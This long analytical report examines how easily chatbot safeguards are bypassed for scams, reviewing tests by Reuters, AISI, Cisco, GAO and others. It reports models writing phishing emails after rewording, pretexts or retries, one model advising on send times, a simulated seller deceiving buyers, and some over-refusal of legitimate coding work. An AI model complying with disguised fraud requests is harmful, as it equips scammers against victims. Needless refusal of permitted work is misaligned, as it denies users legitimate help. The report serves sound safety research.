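# How easily the safety features of consumer chatbots are bypassed, and what this contributes to cybercrime

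## How chatbot safeguards work and what it means to bypass one

Consumer chatbots are AI programs that answer requests from the general public in ordinary language. The best known include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their makers forbid customers to use them for fraud and enforce this rule with safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that stops a chatbot from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters, account monitoring and account bans. A bypass, which much of the research literature calls a "jailbreak", means getting a chatbot to give help that its safeguards are meant to withhold.

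Chatbot safeguards can be bypassed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. The open question is how much time and skill a bypass takes. A refusal that takes a minute of rewording to get around would hardly hinder a criminal who sends thousands of scam emails a day, but one that takes a specialist a week might.

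### The layers

A request usually passes through three checks before the user sees an answer. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, described them to Reuters for a 2025 investigation. Filters first check the request. If the request passes, it goes to the language model, which the company has trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. More filters then check the model's answer.

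The filters are typically AI models themselves. BlueDot Impact's *Input/output filtering*, an introductory explainer, describes them as classifiers, models that sort content into categories. In the British government's chatbot, for example, a language model checks the user's text for signs of a bypass attempt and checks the answer for unwanted material, such as advice on anything illegal, according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. Anthropic runs several classifiers side by side, each for one type of harm, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). When a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer. It blocks the answer entirely only in a narrow set of cases.

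A trained refusal is less definite than a filter's yes-or-no decision. Training makes some answers more likely and others less likely, without adding an explicit rule to the code, so the chatbot's response to a given request is partly a matter of chance.

A fourth layer, in addition to these three checks, monitors accounts. Anthropic summarizes individual conversations and searches the summaries for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. It then warns users or, in severe cases, closes their accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a similar process, in which the company disables the offending account, may ban the same person's other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), consider this technically easier than having the model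 judge requests one at a time. An analyst reviewing an account may have hundreds of requests to examine, and sometimes a completed attack as evidence of intent.

An account ban generally comes after the chatbot has already helped the user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a consultant who used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic closed the account, but the platform ran on its owner's machines with other models, so the ban did not affect it. Nor can a ban undo a scam email that has already been delivered. It can make the next email harder to produce, but how much harder depends on how easily the criminal can get another account.

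All four layers also protect only the company's own service. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run where its maker can't monitor it. An uncensored service is a chatbot that someone sells or shares on the promise that it refuses nothing. Both limit how much a refusal by ChatGPT or Claude can hinder a criminal, who can switch to one of them if bypassing the safeguards is too much trouble and the alternative is good enough for the job.

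### Why fraud is hard to refuse

Phishing messages trick people into giving up money, passwords or personal data. Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI Snake Oil that "phishing emails are just regular emails". A typical one mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, and the model that drafts the email has no access to that page. They argue that the only way to make sure a model refuses every phishing email is to make it refuse to write emails.

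People also have trouble telling phishing emails from legitimate ones. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), a study that used synthetic company emails, participants labeled 25.3% of the phishing emails as legitimate and 11.2% of the legitimate ones as phishing. A chatbot has less information than those participants, who could read the finished email. It receives only a request to write one, with no information about who will send it or to whom.

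Researchers call a request dual-use when it could be legitimate or criminal depending on who asks and why. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) sort requests into benign (clearly harmless), malicious (stating or strongly implying a harmful purpose) and dual-use (unclear in purpose). One of their dual-use examples is a question about regaining access to an account, which could come from the owner or from a thief. A request to write a reminder about an unpaid invoice or an appeal for a charity is also dual-use.

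OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the published rulebook for its models, requires a model to refuse when a user indicates an illicit purpose, even if it would give the same information in another context. When the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should normally assume good intentions and comply, and it should never question the user to determine intent. This also applies to a fraudster who doesn't mention the fraud. The Model Spec lists scamming as a violation that is hard to address through the model's behavior, because the offense lies in what people do with the text afterwards. OpenAI relies mainly on the system around the model to handle such violations.

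*GuardPhish* (2026), a research filter for phishing requests, has the opposite default, classing every request of uncertain purpose as phishing. Its instructions allow invoices, newsletters and meeting requests from authentic senders, but the wording of a request cannot establish that the sender is authentic. A filter of this kind will therefore block some honest people whose requests are ambiguous.

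A company that tightened its chatbot's safeguards would risk losing customers. Willner told Reuters, in an investigation republished by Carrier Management, that AI companies balance enforcing too much against enforcing too little "to keep their products competitive", and that the resulting defenses sometimes block too much and sometimes too little. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said in the same article that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users. GAO also finds that developers' incentives favor performance over security.

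Safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. SC World's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, citing The Register, reports more than 30 complaints in April 2026 about harmless work that Claude Code had flagged as a violation. Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI tool that writes and runs software over many steps. Thirty complaints is very few for a popular product, and people who complain aren't a random sample, but the flagged work included ordinary software development and teaching material on cybersecurity.

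Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to check who is asking for help with security work. Defenders can apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* if its classifiers interrupt their work. OpenAI asks for identification and a professional reason in *Request Daybreak Access*, though it concedes that this will not prevent all misuse. It is hard to see how such checks would work for fraud, because almost everyone has some reason to want a persuasive email, while a penetration tester has an employer who can vouch for the job.

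OpenAI's other response is to rely less on guesses about the user's purpose. Yuan and colleagues show that these guesses are unreliable with an example from o3, an older OpenAI model, which answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material but refused a blunter request for the same figures. They therefore trained GPT-5 to keep its answers harmless whatever the user seems to want, for instance by staying general where detail would be dangerous. On about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, GPT-5's answers to the dual-use ones were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points. This result comes from OpenAI's evaluation of its own product, and the two models differ in much besides this training, though a controlled comparison pointed the same way.

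This approach suits subjects where the danger depends on specific details. A recipe for explosives, for example, leaves little to misuse without the quantities. A scam email has no such details to remove, because the criminal wants the whole polite, plausible message.

The method also has gaps outside fraud. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, from GPT-5.4 down to small open-weight ones, on 115 tasks, each written in benign, dual-use and malicious versions. Each dual-use request came in five wordings with the same meaning. The models answered all five safely in 53% of cases and all five unsafely in 21%. In the remaining 25%, the outcome changed with the wording. General answers that stayed on the risky topic were no safer than direct ones. The grader marked 58% of them unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers that first turned the request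 into a safer task. Fraud was only one of seven subject areas. The grader was also an AI model, and its harm scores for dual-use answers differed from human scores by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But rewording a request takes no skill, and it changed the outcome in about a quarter of cases, which bears directly on how much effort it takes to get past a refusal.

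Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defenses against misuse belong outside the model, in places such as email scanners. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, partly agrees but objects to this as a blanket claim, because safeguards inside the model sometimes make sense. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not call trained refusals useless. A model has much more basis for refusing when a user announces a crime than when the request looks like office correspondence.

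### Three ways to get criminal help

Reports of chatbots "helping criminals" often treat three different events as one. The misuse cases Anthropic published in September 2026 include an example of each, though the examples come from state surveillance and procurement.

A chatbot may grant a prohibited request even when the user does nothing to get around its safeguards. Anthropic found that, across many sessions, Claude had complied with one of several accounts linked to Chinese security agencies, and no safeguard intervened.

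In other cases, the chatbot refuses and the user gets past the refusal. Another of those accounts asked Claude for a report on people whom the authorities regarded as a threat to stability. Claude declined. The user tried again and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". The safeguard did require extra effort from this user, and one can ask how much.

In the remaining case, the user doesn't bypass any safeguards. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to help route restricted goods to Russian customers. He asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic writes that these requests seemed "individually mundane". Stricter refusals would have stopped him only if they had also stopped ordinary purchasing clerks. Much of what a fraudster needs is similarly ordinary, such as translation or a polite reply to a hesitant customer.

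A bypass is not always easy to distinguish from an innocent-looking request. Anthropic's Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that was building phishing pages and spyware, but its safeguards worked less consistently once the group had divided the work into small pieces that could each pass for harmless web development. This counts as a bypass because the group divided the work to get help that Claude would otherwise have withheld, and the planning this took is part of the effort the bypass required.

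### Measuring how easy a bypass is

"Easy" has at least six meanings here, and a bypass can be easy in some of them and hard in others. For example, an expert may need days to find a trick that a novice can then copy in seconds.

| Measure | What it covers | Studies that can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Requests or fresh conversations before one succeeds | Tests with repeated requests; prompt logs |
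| Time | Minutes, hours or days of work | Timed trials; prompt logs with timestamps |
| Skill | What the person had to know beforehand | Trials that compare novices with experts |
| Money | Subscriptions, replacement accounts, paid tools | Test budgets; prices on criminal forums |
| Duration | How long the bypass works before the company closes it or bans the user | Repeat tests at later dates; company reports |
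| Usable output | Whether the help would work in a real crime | Experiments with recipients; trials of the software |

Most published tests report a compliance rate, the share of prohibited requests that a chatbot fulfils, which papers often call the "attack success rate". A single-turn test sends one request and records the answer, so it counts only requests granted at once. A multi-turn test continues the conversation after the first answer, so it can also count requests that the chatbot refuses at first and later fulfils. Neither test covers requests that would not appear on a list of prohibited ones, such as the procurement manager's.

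A low compliance rate can also mislead, because a criminal may ask more than once. Reuters reporters found that a chatbot could refuse a request in one conversation, then write a scam email in response to the identical request in another. If a chatbot grants a certain request with probability *p* in each new conversation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a compliance rate of 10%, seven tries give about a 52% chance of success, and 22 tries give about 90%. Real attempts are not fully independent, chatbots refuse some requests every time, and repeated failures may alert whoever monitors the account. Still, a 90% refusal rate may delay a criminal by only a few minutes.

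Researchers, not criminals, carry out tests of this sort. The best evidence of what offenders do is the prompt log, the record of a user's requests that an AI tool leaves on a computer, but investigators read only the logs of people who failed to hide them. Company reports have the same bias because they cover accounts the company caught, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones.

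How much a bypass helps the person who achieves it depends on uplift, which is what a criminal can do with an AI tool beyond what other available means already allowed. None of the six measures establishes this. Anthropic uses the word for the additional harm that AI makes possible, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Before chatbots, criminals could already buy or copy a phishing kit, a ready-made package of fake web pages and scripts, or turn to cybercrime-as-a-service, renting tools, infrastructure and support instead of building them. Even an easy bypass may therefore add very little for somebody who already has a good kit, while somebody who cannot write a convincing sentence in the victim's language may benefit enough to justify a laborious one.

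## Tests that asked chatbots to write scams

In 2023, the British consumer group Which? tested whether ChatGPT and Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini, would write scams. Computer Weekly's *ChatGPT, Bard, lack effective defences against fraudsters, Which? warns* reports that both refused to write an email that the researchers openly called phishing, and refused again when the researchers left that word out. When the researchers reworded the request a second time to sound more innocent, each chatbot wrote a convincing account-security notice. Both also wrote text messages about a missing parcel, a common pretext for phishing. Google replied that it would keep improving Bard's safeguards, and OpenAI did not respond.

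The notices contained sound advice on securing an account, and Which? acknowledged that one might prompt a recipient to check that nothing was wrong. A criminal would still have had to add a malicious link. But more than half of the members Which? surveyed that year said they looked for poor spelling and grammar to spot a scam, and chatbots rarely make those mistakes.

### The Reuters investigation

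In September 2025 Reuters published a larger test, *We set out to craft a phishing scam*. Reporters tried to get phishing emails aimed at older Americans out of six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, the Chinese assistant DeepSeek, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok wrote a fake charity appeal on request and added a more urgent version without being asked. The other five mostly refused when the intent to defraud was clear, but all five produced deceptive emails after mild persuasion or a simple pretext.

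The exchanges Reuters describes required no technical skill. GPT-5, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, refused once and complied with the second message. Meta AI refused twice and complied with the third. In one test, Gemini complied immediately. It wrote an email that the reporter had openly called phishing, labeled it educational, and then advised on the best hours to send it. ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek also wrote fake tax demands and bank alerts. Each refused at first and complied when the reporter offered an excuse.

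Some of these may not count as bypasses. After refusing, GPT-5 wrote what it called ethical fundraising emails for a fictional charity, with places for links. A real charity could send the same text, so the chatbot may have switched to a task it would do for anyone. That explanation doesn't work for the fake tax demands, since no private person has a legitimate reason to send one.

The chatbots were also inconsistent. Grok refused one request, then granted the identical request a few minutes later in a new conversation. ChatGPT and Meta AI did much the same with another pair of requests, which Claude and Gemini refused every time, according to the version of the article in Carrier Management. But Gemini turned down one journalist's request for a phishing email and granted a similar request from a colleague the same day. Neither Claude nor Gemini is on the list of chatbots that wrote the tax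 and bank messages, or on the list of four that gave detailed advice on running a fraud campaign from start to finish. Claude still wrote some of the phishing emails in the investigation, so its refusals were better than most but not reliable.

Google said some of Gemini's answers had violated its policies. It said it had retrained the chatbot and added safeguards, but declined to describe them. Reuters did not report retesting Gemini, so the effect of the retraining is unknown. Meta called the problem an industry-wide challenge. Anthropic and OpenAI cited their account bans, and OpenAI declined to comment on the test results. xAI and DeepSeek did not respond.

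The investigation shows that people without special training could get scam messages from all six products, often within a few messages. It doesn't show how often attempts fail, because the reporters were looking for successes and published no count of their requests or the refusals. Company tests that use a fixed list of requests have a different limit, since a chatbot can refuse almost all of them and still comply when a user asks again. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes its recent models as close to perfect on the company's standard set of prohibited requests, yet Reuters got scam messages from GPT-5 with little trouble.

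### Heiding and Lermen's 240 requests

Fred Heiding, the Harvard phishing researcher who worked with Reuters, also co-wrote *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025). For this study, he and Lermen made 240 requests, 40 to each of six models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Of each model's 40 requests, ten were openly criminal, ten gave no purpose, ten gave a false professional pretext, and ten asserted that the safeguards were off.

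Another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers. It counted a phishing message as compliance even if the chatbot had added a disclaimer, and counted vague or purely defensive information as a refusal. GPT-5 and Claude complied least. Each of the other four models complied at least 70% of the time in one or more categories, and some almost never refused in certain categories.

The 70% figure represents seven requests out of ten. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40% to 89%, so the test can't distinguish a model that complies slightly less than half the time from one that nearly always does. Even a model that refused all ten requests in a category might comply with as many as 28% of similar ones. These intervals are, if anything, too narrow, because the researchers wrote a few requests by hand and had a version of Grok generate variations on them, and ten similar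 requests provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Reporting each model's worst category inflates the result further. A model with a 50% chance of complying with any request, whatever the category, would have a 17% chance of complying with at least seven out of ten in a given category, and a 53% chance of doing so in at least one of four. "At least 70% in some category" is therefore a weaker finding than it sounds, although chance can't easily explain a model that refuses almost nothing.

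The grader is a second source of error. Heiding and Lermen don't report checking its verdicts against those of human graders, and it belongs to the same family as one of the models it graded. It also had to judge answers to requests that stated no purpose, such as a request for a message from a relative who needs money. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should assume good intentions in such cases. A high compliance rate in that category would mostly reflect how ordinary the requests look, and would be weak evidence that refusals can be overcome.

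Heiding and Lermen tested the models through developer access, which connects a program directly to the model without the instructions a company adds in its consumer app. This probably made some models look less safe than the products people use. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, a later model, handled harmful requests better in the Claude app than through developer access because of the app's safety instructions. The Reuters reporters used the consumer chatbots and still succeeded with all six, so the missing instructions can't explain the whole result. But the two tests came from one collaboration and shared a researcher, so they don't independently confirm each other.

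Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* that Heiding and Lermen sent only single requests. This probably makes the models' safeguards look stronger than they are. In the first exchange that Reuters describes, GPT-5 would have passed on the first message and failed on the second. Because the test has errors in both directions, its exact percentages deserve little weight. The differences between the highest- and lowest-scoring models are probably real, but OpenAI, Anthropic and others have since replaced the models tested.

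### Asking again

Heiding and Lermen note that users can easily rerun a request or change it slightly. Retrying matters most with the chatbots that refuse most often. If a chatbot complies with 10% of requests and each attempt is independent, a user has a 65% chance of getting at least one scam email in ten tries. The table applies the same calculation to other compliance rates.

| Compliance rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 50 attempts |
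|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A fraudster can send one good email to thousands of people, so one success may be all they need.

Real attempts are not independent, however. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, while varying the settings that control randomness. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got different kinds of response across the 20 attempts, and the rest got the same kind every time. Some of the changes were only between a refusal and partial help, so the share of requests that went from refusal to full compliance was probably smaller.

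An average compliance rate doesn't show this pattern. A chatbot that always refuses 80 out of 100 scam requests and grants each of the other 20 half the time has a compliance rate of 10%, the same as before. But if a user tries every request ten times, only about 20 of the 100 will succeed, while the formula that treats attempts as independent predicts 65. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also assumes independence, which he calls a practical approximation. He lists temporary conditions on the company's servers and limits on how fast a user can send requests among the things that could link one answer to the next.

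Rewording a refused request seems to work better than repeating it. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, refused more than 94% of reworded requests, but about a third of the original requests succeeded in at least one wording. Rewording overcame the refusal more than 20% of the time for some written material, such as ransom notes, but never for working malware. This is a problem for fraud prevention, because most of what a fraudster wants from a chatbot is text.

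Failed attempts can also make later ones harder. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse more readily when the company's systems have flagged a user as potentially high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A company that notices repeated refused scam requests may also close the account. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and each refusal carried a 10% risk of a ban, a user would get the scam email before losing the account only about 53% of the time, even with no limit on attempts. The ban risk here is hypothetical, and none of these tests measured the real one. If it is very low, or if new accounts are easy to get, bans would barely reduce the user's chance of eventually getting the email.

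OpenAI now accounts for repeated attempts in some of its tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which automated attackers held conversations with the model and adapted to its answers. The attackers had *n* attempts, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI tested the model without the filters that protect the public service, so the service should be harder to bypass than these results suggest. The implications for scams are less clear. The card's other main test of resistance to bypasses, a fixed set of adversarial requests, covers biology, violence and cybersecurity but not fraud.

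### Tests on newer models

The evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic on their 2026 models is mixed. OpenAI writes in its safety overview that Astra handles requests to commit fraud more safely than its predecessor when it acts as an agent, but gives no figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different levels of safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though the app's safety instructions again helped. Neither company gives a separate result for scam writing, and both were evaluating their own products.

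Mai and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute ran the largest independent test of fraud requests. The newest models in their February 2026 paper, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. With advice from law enforcement, they wrote sequences of 12 requests that each followed a romance scam, an impersonation of a chief executive or an identity theft from planning to expansion. Each sequence had one version that stated the criminal purpose and another that disguised it. They ran these on 14 models, for 20,088 evaluations in total, and an AI grader scored every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 6 (a tool that carries out the task almost on its own).

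The models gave little usable help. On the scale for ready-to-use material, 88.5% of the answers scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more, the level at which a criminal could use the material immediately. The disguised versions scored 0.86 points higher on average. Placing bypasses in the model's standing instructions, including publicly available ones, made no measurable difference. Two open-weight models that had been retrained not to refuse reached the ready-to-use level in 22.5% of their answers.

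The two tests asked for different things, which helps explain why these results differ from those of Reuters. Reuters counted one deceptive email as a success. Writing to the victim is only one of the six stages that Mai and colleagues covered, and many of their requests sought technical or organizational advice. Their requests were also fixed in advance, so nobody pressed a chatbot that had refused, and many of them openly mentioned a crime. Mai and colleagues say that more skilled attempts would probably get more help. It seems that the chatbots of 2025 would write a scam message for a moderately persistent user but were much less useful as a source of advice on the whole crime.

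A third use is to have the model converse with the victim. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), who works at F-Secure, a company that sells security products, tested this on ten current models in November 2026. Each model played a seller on an online marketplace who offers free furniture but wants a delivery fee in advance, a common scam in which the goods never arrive. A second copy of the same model played the buyer, who ranged from credulous to very guarded. The seller's instructions were plain and included no technique for bypassing safety features.

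The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), typically by the third turn. The table shows the results of each model's 120 conversations.

| Model | Refused, or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer paid in advance | Buyer left, or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 104 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 10 | 102 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 99 | 4 |
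| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 1 | 92 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 90 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 12 | 89 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 78 | 1 |
| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 1 | 58 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 25 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking differs sharply from the one in 2025. Grok, which wrote scam emails readily for Reuters, was the only model that refused every time. Successors of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the two models that complied least in Heiding and Lermen's test, almost never refused. The tasks differ too much to show that one company's safeguards improved while another's declined, but the 2025 results would have been a poor guide to which chatbots refused in the later test.

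Claude Opus 5.5 refused just three times, but in 88 conversations it agreed that the buyer would pay nothing until the furniture arrived, which makes the scam worthless. In this test too, counting only refusals would have been misleading, because Opus would have scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose buyers paid in advance three times as often.

How badly the 61% reflects on the models depends on how one reads the seller's instructions. Squire regards them as a plain description of a well-known scam, but they never say that the furniture doesn't exist or that the seller won't deliver it. A model could take them as coming from a pushy but honest seller, and the reasoning that gives the paper its title interprets them that way. On this reading, many of the models granted a dual-use request, and there was no refusal to bypass. The distinction matters much less to a fraudster, who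 gets a working sales chatbot either way.

It is harder to excuse the 133 conversations in which the seller identified a possible scam in its own reasoning or messages and the buyer still paid. Kimi K3 gave an invented phone number to the most guarded buyer in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. *GuardPhish* tested eight older open-weight models with 800 phishing requests. Similarly, several of the models that were good at labeling such requests as phishing still wrote the messages at high rates.

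Generating both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents for each time a simulated buyer paid the upfront fee of $35 or $70. The payment rates can't be used to estimate how often human victims would pay, because Squire's instructions made the buyers persuadable and told them that they were in a simulation. Each model played both parts, so one that makes a suspicious buyer will also look like a safer seller. Squire, like Heiding and Lermen, used developer access, which let her write the seller's standing instructions. A real fraudster would also need a marketplace account that moderators don't close and a way to move the money.

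## How much time experts need to get past safeguards

Reporters without special training needed only a few messages to get scam emails from consumer chatbots. Some specialists attempt the harder task of finding one method that makes a chatbot answer almost any prohibited request in a given field, and they record how long it takes. Their times show how strong safeguards can be when a company puts real effort into them.

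### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. To test safeguards, its experts pose as attackers and look for a "universal jailbreak", a single bypass that works on many different malicious requests. They have found one for every system they tested, according to the institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

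The Institute compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of the earlier model, using a bypass that was already public. The later model took more than seven hours of expert work, about 40 times as long, and required a new bypass.

Both times are for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The Institute found much less progress on other subjects. In a talk that December, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, whose team runs these tests, said that one model took about five hours to bypass for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. By this measure, its safeguards against those other requests were about as weak as the biological safeguards of the older model in the Institute's comparison.

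Neither the report nor the talk gives a separate time for fraud or cybercrime. The 10-minute figure covers "other harmful categories" as a group, and some of these may be much better defended than others. There are reasons to expect fraud to be among the less defended. The Institute notes that companies often build extra monitoring for only one type of misuse, and that a subject with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend without blocking honest users. Fraud lacks that advantage because scam emails resemble ordinary ones. The Institute also found, much as the tests with fraud requests did, that models answered some malicious requests without any bypass.

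The 40-fold increase is less precise than it sounds because the two times measure different kinds of work. The 10 minutes covers finding and applying a bypass that someone else had invented, while the seven hours includes inventing one. The later model's safeguards were still clearly better, since the experts had to devise a new bypass.

The Institute also doesn't name the models, so they may come from different companies. Davies reports that experts needed between 30 minutes and five hours to get past the safeguards of different companies' latest models. Because models of about the same age can differ tenfold, comparing one earlier model with one later model can't separate progress over time from differences between companies. Some of the improvement is probably real, because several companies had added new training and monitoring between the two tests. But the UK AI Security Institute cautions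 in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that "This progress is not universal."

Davies himself calls time "a pretty rough metric". He says his team came up with more sophisticated attacks whenever the defenders made progress. If the team would need less time to get past the same safeguard today than it did two years ago, a rise in its times understates how much the safeguards have improved.

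More capable models don't seem to have much stronger safeguards. The Institute and the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people attacked many models, and compared the results with the models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge. Differences in those scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well the models resisted attack. The Institute concludes that the amount of work a company puts into its defenses matters most.

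### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

The next large comparison, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), measured how often attacks succeeded but did not time the attackers. It tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so benefits if customers believe the models' own safeguards are inadequate.

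In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 requests. In the multi-turn test, where the attacker could adapt to the model's answers, Conley and Chang counted 6,986 attacks over 1,456 conversations. Compliance ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% in the single-turn test and from 7.89% to 88.30% in the multi-turn test. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Single-turn compliance | Multi-turn compliance |
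|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

The other six models (four Claude models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4) complied with 12% to 16% of the multi-turn attacks. The smaller versions complied with fewer attacks than the full GPT-5.4, which fits the Institute's finding that a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to bypass.

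Conley and Chang conclude that a good single-turn result is a poor guide to how a model will respond to a persistent user. GPT-5.4's compliance rate was nine times as high in the multi-turn test as in the single-turn test. But persistence may not explain the whole increase. Amazon's three Nova models complied far less often in the multi-turn test, and a follow-up message can't undo an answer that a chatbot has already given. The two tests must therefore differ in more than the number of messages, perhaps in what the attackers asked for or in how Cisco counted successes.

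Cisco's multi-turn figures are shares of attacks, not conversations, so they also don't show how often a criminal who needs only one answer would get it in a conversation. Each conversation contained an average of 4.8 attacks. Suppose every conversation with Claude Opus 4.5 had exactly that average. Its 11.16% success rate could then mean that about 11% of conversations produced prohibited help, if the successes all fell in the same few conversations. If no conversation had more than one success, the share would be about 54%.

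Other features of the test make the models look less safe than the products people use. Cisco chose many of its requests because they were likely to get past safeguards, and it tested the models without the filters and standing instructions of a finished app. Small differences in the multi-turn ranking mean little because the test averaged fewer than 100 conversations per model.

In the single-turn test, the models complied most often with requests for hate speech (27.53%), profanity (26.46%) and specialized advice (23.18%). In the multi-turn test, murder had the highest rate, at 61.33%, but that figure is based on 75 attacks, or five per model. Conley and Chang's discussion gives no compliance rate for fraud in either test. The headline figures can't be used to estimate how often these models would help with a scam, because they include requests for content such as profanity, which does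 little to help a criminal.

In Cisco's comparison, the choice of chatbot affected the success rate much more than the choice of approach. The attackers used five general conversational approaches, with average success rates ranging from about 20% to 30%. Within each approach, however, the success rates for the most and least compliant models differed by at least 79 percentage points. An attacker needs no expertise to try another chatbot.

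Changing a setting can greatly affect how often a chatbot complies with attacks. Grok 4.1 Fast complied with 88.30% of multi-turn attacks when it answered immediately, but with 43.47% when it reasoned first. A user who doesn't know about this setting could get a much more or less compliant chatbot by accident.

### Twelve hours with ordinary accounts

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 under conditions closer to an ordinary user's, and released the results that November in *Artificial Intelligence*. Its investigators were "posing as ordinary users", as Meyer (2026) writes in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*. They sought plans for physical attacks, so the results are relevant to cybercrime only for the time and skill the investigators needed.

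All four chatbots provided a plan that GAO considered feasible, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators triggered a safeguard in every chatbot, such as a refusal, the removal of an answer or the suspension of an account. They got around these with common techniques, whereas the Institute's experts had to invent a bypass for the later model.

The 12 hours is an upper limit for the whole job, including choosing a target and working out the details, so getting past the safeguards may have taken a small part of that time. But the figure may leave out preparation, since the audit began in December 2025, months before the tests, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). GAO adds that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

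The investigators tested each chatbot only once, ABC News reported in *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four attempts succeeded, which shows that each product could be bypassed, but another investigator might have taken more or less time, or failed. The companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the test.

They also objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have turned up the same material, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). This is a fair objection to any claim about uplift, but it has no bearing on whether the safeguards failed. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new and argues that the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months, but it did not have a second team do the work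 without AI.

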